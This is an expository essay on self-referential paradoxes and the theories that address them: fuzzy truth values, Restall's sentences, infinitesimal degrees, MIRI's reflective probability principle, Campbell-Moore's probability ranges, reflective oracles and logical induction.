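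The argument works only because the language can't express discontinuous operations. Suppose we added an operator "A has value exactly 0", which yields 1 if a is 0 and 0 otherwise. A sentence equivalent to the claim that its own value is exactly 0 would have no consistent value, which is the strengthened liar again. We can approximate the operator by negating a strong "or" of many copies of A, since the result drops to 0 once a reaches a small fraction. One defender of the theory, in the discussion of *Infinitesimally False*, the essay by Demski and a co-author, concedes that this is a real compromise, but a smaller one than many rival theories require.

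The essay quotes Field's verdict that, for sentences without quantifiers, this theory was in some ways the most successful he had considered so far in his book *Saving Truth from Paradox*. He abandoned it because of what happens when we add quantifiers.

### Restall's sentences

Let R₁ be a sentence R, let R₂ be "R and R" with the strong "and", let R₃ contain three copies of R, and so on. Each added copy lowers the value by the amount R falls short of 1, until the value reaches 0. If R has value 0.99, then R₂ has 0.98, R₅₀ has 0.5, and R₁₀₀ and all later sentences have 0. Now let R be equivalent to "for some n, Rₙ is not true".

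- If R has value 1, then so does every Rₙ. "Rₙ is not true" therefore has value 0 for every n, and so does R.
- If R has a value below 1, then Rₙ has value 0 once n is large enough. "Rₙ is not true" then has value 1, and so does R.

Both cases are impossible. Yet if the quantifier covered only the first nine sentences, R could have value 0.9. R₉ would then fall short of 1 by nine times 0.1, so its value would be 0.1, and "R₉ is not true" would have value 0.9, the same as R. With the first 99 sentences, R could have value 0.99. The consistent value approaches 1 as we include more sentences, but 1 is not consistent when we include all of them. The quantifier over all numbers isn't continuous here, because enough repetitions turn any shortfall from 1, however small, into complete falsehood.

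Clemens (2008), in the *Minutes* of a University of Connecticut logic group, records how to produce these sentences in arithmetic. A program takes the code of a formula meant to list the family. It first outputs the sentence "not everything later on the list is true", and each further output adds one more copy of that sentence with the strong "and". Diagonalisation then gives a formula that lists exactly what the program produces from that formula's own code.

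Some infinite families of sentences can be given consistent values. In a series devised by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, each sentence is equivalent to the claim that all the later ones are untrue. The series is paradoxical in classical logic, but with degrees of truth we can give every sentence the value ½.

Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, also showed that Peano arithmetic in this logic collapses into classical Peano arithmetic. Intermediate values therefore appear only when we add T. The theory with T and the T-schema is ω-inconsistent, like the theories in McGee's theorem. It proves R, which is equivalent to the claim that some Rₙ is not true, but it also proves each Rₙ, because repeating a sentence with value 1 does not lower the value.

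Reading the quantifiers as strong connectives does not avoid the problem. They normally behave like weak connectives with infinitely many parts, and Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT$^ω$ and Łukasiewicz-models*, found that models with the strong reading are also inconsistent with transparent truth. On the strong reading, "for every x, T('S')" joins infinitely many copies of S, so it has value 1 if S does and 0 otherwise. If S is equivalent to the negation of that quantified sentence, S has no consistent value.

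### Infinitesimal degrees

Demski and a co-author think Field gave up too soon. They propose adding values that are closer to 1 than any real number below 1, so that R can fall short of 1 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every fraction 1/n. The shortfall then stays infinitesimal if we repeat R any ordinary number of times.

We can't simply add infinitesimals and keep the old rule for "for every", which takes the highest number that no instance falls below. Suppose the instances have the values 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Among the real numbers, the rule gives 0. But if e is a positive infinitesimal, then e, 2e, 3e and so on are also below every instance, and there is no highest number below them all.

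The essay therefore uses nonstandard analysis, a version of calculus with infinitesimals. It includes an infinite whole number H, which is larger than every ordinary whole number but obeys the same first-order rules. The quantifiers now take the minimum or maximum over H instances. If R falls short of 1 by e, the repetition with H copies has the lowest value in the family, 1 − H × e. "For some n, Rₙ is not true" therefore has value H × e. This must equal the value of R, 1 − e, so e is 1/(H + 1). The same calculation gave 0.9 for nine sentences.

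The authors doubt whether this gives arithmetic its own truth predicate. If quantifiers cover at most H numbers, the theory may have fewer numbers than Peano arithmetic. They worry, but do not claim to have proved, that they may have found only a way to build an ordered series of theories, each able to express truth for the smaller ones but not for itself. That would be Tarski's hierarchy again.

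I think the worry is justified. H obeys the same rules as a finite number, so a range of numbers that stops at H has a last member, just as a range that stops at 9 does. The successor of that last number lies outside the range, so "Every number has a successor", one of the most basic truths of arithmetic, is false. The construction avoids Restall's contradiction by treating infinity as a very large finite number, and Restall's argument never applied to finite families.

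### From degrees of truth to probabilities

Unlike a degree of truth, which belongs to a sentence, a probability belongs to a reasoner, who can be unsure about a sentence that is simply true or false. Probabilities therefore let us keep classical logic. An agent can give the liar probability ½ and still give "the liar or its negation" probability 1, because the probability of a compound sentence doesn't depend only on the probabilities of its parts.

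In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász used this idea to look for an agent that could trust its successors. MIRI announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The agent's language has a symbol for the agent's own probabilities instead of a truth predicate. P(A) is the probability that the agent actually gives to A, and P('A') is the expression in its language for that number. The agent can be wrong about P('A'), just as people can be wrong about how confident they are.

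We require P to be coherent, which means the following:

- Every theorem of the agent's theory has probability 1, and every contradiction has probability 0.
- P(A) is always the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B).

The agent is certain of A if P(A) = 1. Ideally, it would know its own probabilities exactly, so that for any number, it would be certain that P(A) is below that number if it is, and certain that it isn't if it isn't. No coherent P can satisfy this. Let E be equivalent to "P('E') < 1", which is the earlier liar about certainty written with probabilities. If P(E) is below 1, the agent is certain of that, and therefore of E, so P(E) is also 1, a contradiction. If P(E) is 1, the agent is certain of that too, and therefore of "not E", so P(E) is also 0, again a contradiction.

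### Knowing one's probabilities almost exactly

The 2013 solution is to give up exact self-knowledge at boundaries. Its reflection principle is that, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

If P(A) is 0.42, for example, the agent is certain that P('A') lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and also between 0.4199 and 0.4201. But the principle doesn't require it to be certain that P('A') is exactly 0.42. Conversely, if the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that P('A') is between a and b inclusive, then P(A) is in that range. If P(A) were outside the range, then by the principle the agent would be certain that P('A') was outside it too.

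To see how this avoids a contradiction, let W be equivalent to "P('W') < 0.3".

| Actual value of P(W) | What the agent is certain of | What P(W) would then have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | P('W') is below 0.3, so W is true | 1 |
| Above 0.3 | P('W') is above 0.3, so W is false | 0 |
| Exactly 0.3 | P('W') is as close to 0.3 as we like, but not which side it is on | Anything from 0 to 1 |

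Only the last row is consistent, so P(W) is 0.3. Since W is the claim that P('W') is below 0.3, the agent assigns 30% probability to P('W') being below 0.3 and 70% to it being 0.3 or higher. But the agent is certain that P('W') is above 0.2999. Programmers face a similar limit, because they can't rely on exact comparisons between numbers that a computer has rounded.

This also rules out an agent that gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, because it would amount to a classical truth predicate, which W does not allow.

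### Why such probabilities exist

The table for W also illustrates the idea behind the existence proof. If we plot the required value of P(W) against its actual value, we get a horizontal line at height 1 up to 0.3 and another at height 0 after it. At exactly 0.3 every height is allowed, so a vertical line connects the two and crosses the diagonal at 0.3. Without that vertical line, the graph would miss the diagonal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to maps like this, which can return a set of points instead of a single point.

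The proof applies it to all sentences at once. We start with a consistent theory S that doesn't contain the symbol P, then consider every coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of the language with P added. For each assignment P, let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments Q that describe P correctly, meaning that Q gives probability 1 to "a < P('A') < b" whenever P(A) lies strictly between a and b. An assignment P obeys the reflection principle exactly when it belongs to F(P).

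1. F(P) is never empty. Take an interpretation that makes S true, and let the symbol P stand for the actual assignment P. Let Q give probability 1 to every sentence that is true there and 0 to the rest.
2. If two assignments belong to F(P), so does any weighted average of them, because an average of 1 and 1 is 1.
3. Suppose the assignments P₁, P₂, … approach P, each Qₙ belongs to F(Pₙ), and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q. If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(A) from some n on. From there on, Qₙ gives "a < P('A') < b" probability 1, so Q does too. Therefore Q belongs to F(P).
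4. The space of coherent assignments is closed under averages and under limits, and every value in it lies between 0 and 1. For such a space, a version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many dimensions says that a map with the properties in lines 1 to 3 has some P that belongs to F(P).

The principle needs strict inequalities because of line 3. If it also covered the case where P(A) equals b, every Pₙ(A) could be slightly above b, and the argument would fail.

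### What the agent still can't do

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable P exists but gives no method for finding one. If the agent's theory includes arithmetic, no program can calculate such a P, even roughly. The agent gives probability 1 to every sentence its theory proves and 0 to every sentence the theory refutes. A program that got within 0.2 of the right probabilities could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this.

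The sentence E, equivalent to "P('E') < 1", has stranger consequences. If P(E) were below 1, some rational number would lie between it and 1. By the reflection principle, the agent would be certain that P('E') was below that number, and therefore certain of E, which contradicts P(E) being below 1. So P(E) is 1, and the agent is certain that P('E') is below 1. But by the reflection principle, it is also certain that P('E') is above every rational number below 1. The agent therefore believes that its probability for E is less than 1 by an infinitesimal.

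This conflicts with a common requirement on probabilities, countable additivity. For sentences about numbers, it requires the probability of "for some n, A(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of "A(0) or A(1) or … or A(n)" as n increases. Let A(n) be "P('E') is at most 1 − 1/(n + 1)". The agent is certain that P('E') is below 1, so it is certain that some A(n) is true. But it gives each A(n) probability 0, and therefore gives any finite disjunction of them probability 0 too. *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore's doctoral thesis (2016), traces the failure to E and credits the observation to Hannes Leitgeb. The failure follows from the reflection principle itself, so every P that obeys the principle violates countable additivity, however its existence is proved.

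An agent with beliefs like these about the dam would be certain that some version of itself will make the urgent repair, but also certain of each version that it won't. The principle forces such beliefs only about sentences like E. But they have the same structure as an ω-inconsistent theory, which Restall also found for degrees of truth.

The agent can't be certain of the reflection principle either. In a language with enough names, E can be the sentence "P('E') < 1". (We can ignore the lower bound, since no probability is negative.) For E, the principle is then "if P('E') < 1, then P('E') = 1". This is true exactly when P('E') isn't below 1, so it is equivalent to "not E". Since P(E) is 1, the agent gives this instance probability 0, so it is certain that the principle fails even though it obeys the principle.

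Decisions raise a further problem. Suppose an agent can either take 5 coins or accept a bet that pays 10 coins if G is false and nothing otherwise, where G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1". As with W, P(G) is 0.1, so the bet is worth 9 coins on average. But suppose the agent never bets, and it values each action by supposing that it takes that action. It then gives probability 0 to betting. By the reflection principle, it is certain that P('the agent bets') is smaller than every positive fraction, but it needn't be certain that this number is 0. The probability of G given that the agent bets is a ratio of two such tiny numbers, and the principle puts no useful limit on it. The agent may be certain that this ratio is close to 1. If so, the bet looks almost worthless, so the agent takes the 5 coins, and its belief that it never bets is correct.

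If the agent always takes the best action, we can't also require the reflection principle to hold under the supposition of each action. Under the supposition that the agent takes a worse action, it would still know its own expectations well enough to see that another action is better. It would then know that it doesn't take the worse one, which contradicts the supposition.

### Probabilities with a range

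Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, keeps Kripke's gaps and extends them to probabilities, so some sentences have only a range of probabilities. Her thesis gives everyday cases of the problem. In one, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she can't pretend. She will therefore get the promotion if and only if her degree of belief that she will get it is below ½, which makes the case behave like a liar sentence. In another, which behaves like a truth-teller, a yoga student can do a handstand if and only if the student's degree of belief in succeeding is at least ½.

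The construction starts with a set of possible worlds. At each world, the agent has a probability measure over the set. Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws one and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. This gives three worlds, one for each colour. If the ball is blue or red, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of those two worlds.

We now run Kripke's stages at all the worlds together. At first, "the ball is blue" is true at the blue world and false at the other two. At the next stage, "the probability that the ball is blue is ½" becomes true at the blue and red worlds. A stage later, so does the claim that the agent is certain of this. In general, the rule for "P('A') ≥ r" is:

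- It is true if the worlds where A is already true have a total measure of at least r.
- It is false if the worlds where A is already false have a total measure of more than 1 − r, because A can then never become true at enough worlds.
- Otherwise it has no value yet.

For example, suppose the agent assigns probability ⅓ to each of three worlds, and A is true at the first, false at the second and without a value at the third. Then "P('A') ≥ 0.3" is true and "P('A') ≥ 0.7" is false. "P('A') ≥ 0.5" has no value, because it depends on A's value at the third world. So A has a probability between ⅓ and ⅔.

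Giving A a value at more worlds never reverses a verdict, so the jump is monotone and leads to fixed points. In the minimal fixed point, grounded sentences have an exact probability, while the liar has the range from 0 to 1. A sentence equivalent to "my probability is below ½" also has the range from 0 to 1, because its truth value depends on its probability, and its range can't narrow until it has a truth value at some world. "The coin lands heads or the liar is true" has the range from ½ to 1 if the coin is fair and the agent hasn't seen the result.

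Campbell-Moore then closes off the language, as Kripke does, so that every sentence is true or false. "The liar's probability is above 0" and "the liar's probability is below 1" both come out false. She proposes stating self-knowledge with the help of the truth predicate:

if T('P('A') ≥ r'), then P(P('A') ≥ r) = 1,

with a matching principle for "not P('A') ≥ r". If the agent's measures never leave any doubt about what those measures are, both principles hold at every fixed point. They don't lead to a contradiction about "my probability is below ½", because T holds neither of the claim that its probability is at least ½ nor of that claim's negation. The 2013 principle instead applies to every sentence but leaves out exact boundaries.

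Her approach can also respect countable additivity, since the upper and lower ends of the ranges are countably additive whenever the measures on worlds are. The thesis shows that if the structure has finitely many worlds, or if its measures are countably additive, we can't replace the ranges with single classical probabilities that match the measures on worlds. The proof adapts McGee's theorem, with certainty in place of truth. The replacement is also impossible if the agent always knows her own measures exactly, because of sentences like "my probability is below ½".

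But the ranges don't replace Kripke's gaps. If the worlds differ only in facts about truth and probability, then in the minimal fixed point a true sentence has probability 1, a false one has probability 0, and every sentence without a truth value has the whole range from 0 to 1. The liar's range therefore adds no information beyond its gap. "The liar or its negation" also has the whole range, but the thesis includes a supervaluational version, in which an agent has a set of probability functions instead of one, that restores the sentence's probability to 1.

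### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano narrowed the problem in 2015. Their reflective oracles answer questions about programs, not about arbitrary sentences. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while running. A question consists of a program that outputs 0 or 1, possibly using coin tosses and the same oracle, together with a fraction p. If the program always finishes, the answers work as follows:

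- If the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If that probability is below p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of yes.

A program can ask an oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.3, then do the opposite. A definite yes would make it always output 0, and a definite no would make it always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time. Because this probability equals the threshold, the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The numbers are the same as for W, and Kakutani's theorem again shows that a suitable oracle exists.

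The randomness is useful when agents predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who could predict the other's choice with certainty would always win, so they can't both do this. If both players consult a reflective oracle and choose their best response, each shows heads half the time, which is the standard solution in game theory. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approximate some reflective oracle by repeatedly revising its answers, though it can't determine when an answer is close to final. The oracle is no help with a claim such as Goldbach's conjecture unless we can turn the claim into a question about what some program outputs.

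### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues took a different approach in *Logical Induction* (2016), which describes a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and improves them over time. The paper treats these probabilities as daily prices in a market. A share in a sentence A pays 1 if A turns out to be true and 0 if false. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares, and the market sets its prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

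For each day n, let Wₙ be equivalent to "the price of Wₙ on day n is below 0.3". If the price were clearly below 0.3 on infinitely many of these days, a trader could buy on those days and profit each time, because the shares would pay 1. If it were clearly above 0.3 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling. The prices therefore approach 0.3 as n grows. The program uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find each day's prices, so a trader's orders must depend continuously on the prices. A trader who switched abruptly from buying below 0.3 to selling above it would recreate the jump that makes the classical liar paradoxical.

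The market also comes to assign accurate probabilities to claims about its own prices. If the price of A on a given day lies between two bounds by a small margin, the market assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that it does, and the error shrinks to zero over time. This is an approximate, computable version of the 2013 principle. But the guarantees hold only in the long run and don't specify when the prices become reliable, and the known procedure is far too slow to use.

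The final probabilities, which the prices approach but no program can compute, also violate countable additivity, for a more ordinary reason than E. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each number has a final probability of 1 of not coding a proof of 0 = 1. But if the market relies on the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the final probability that no number codes such a proof is below 1, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that none does.
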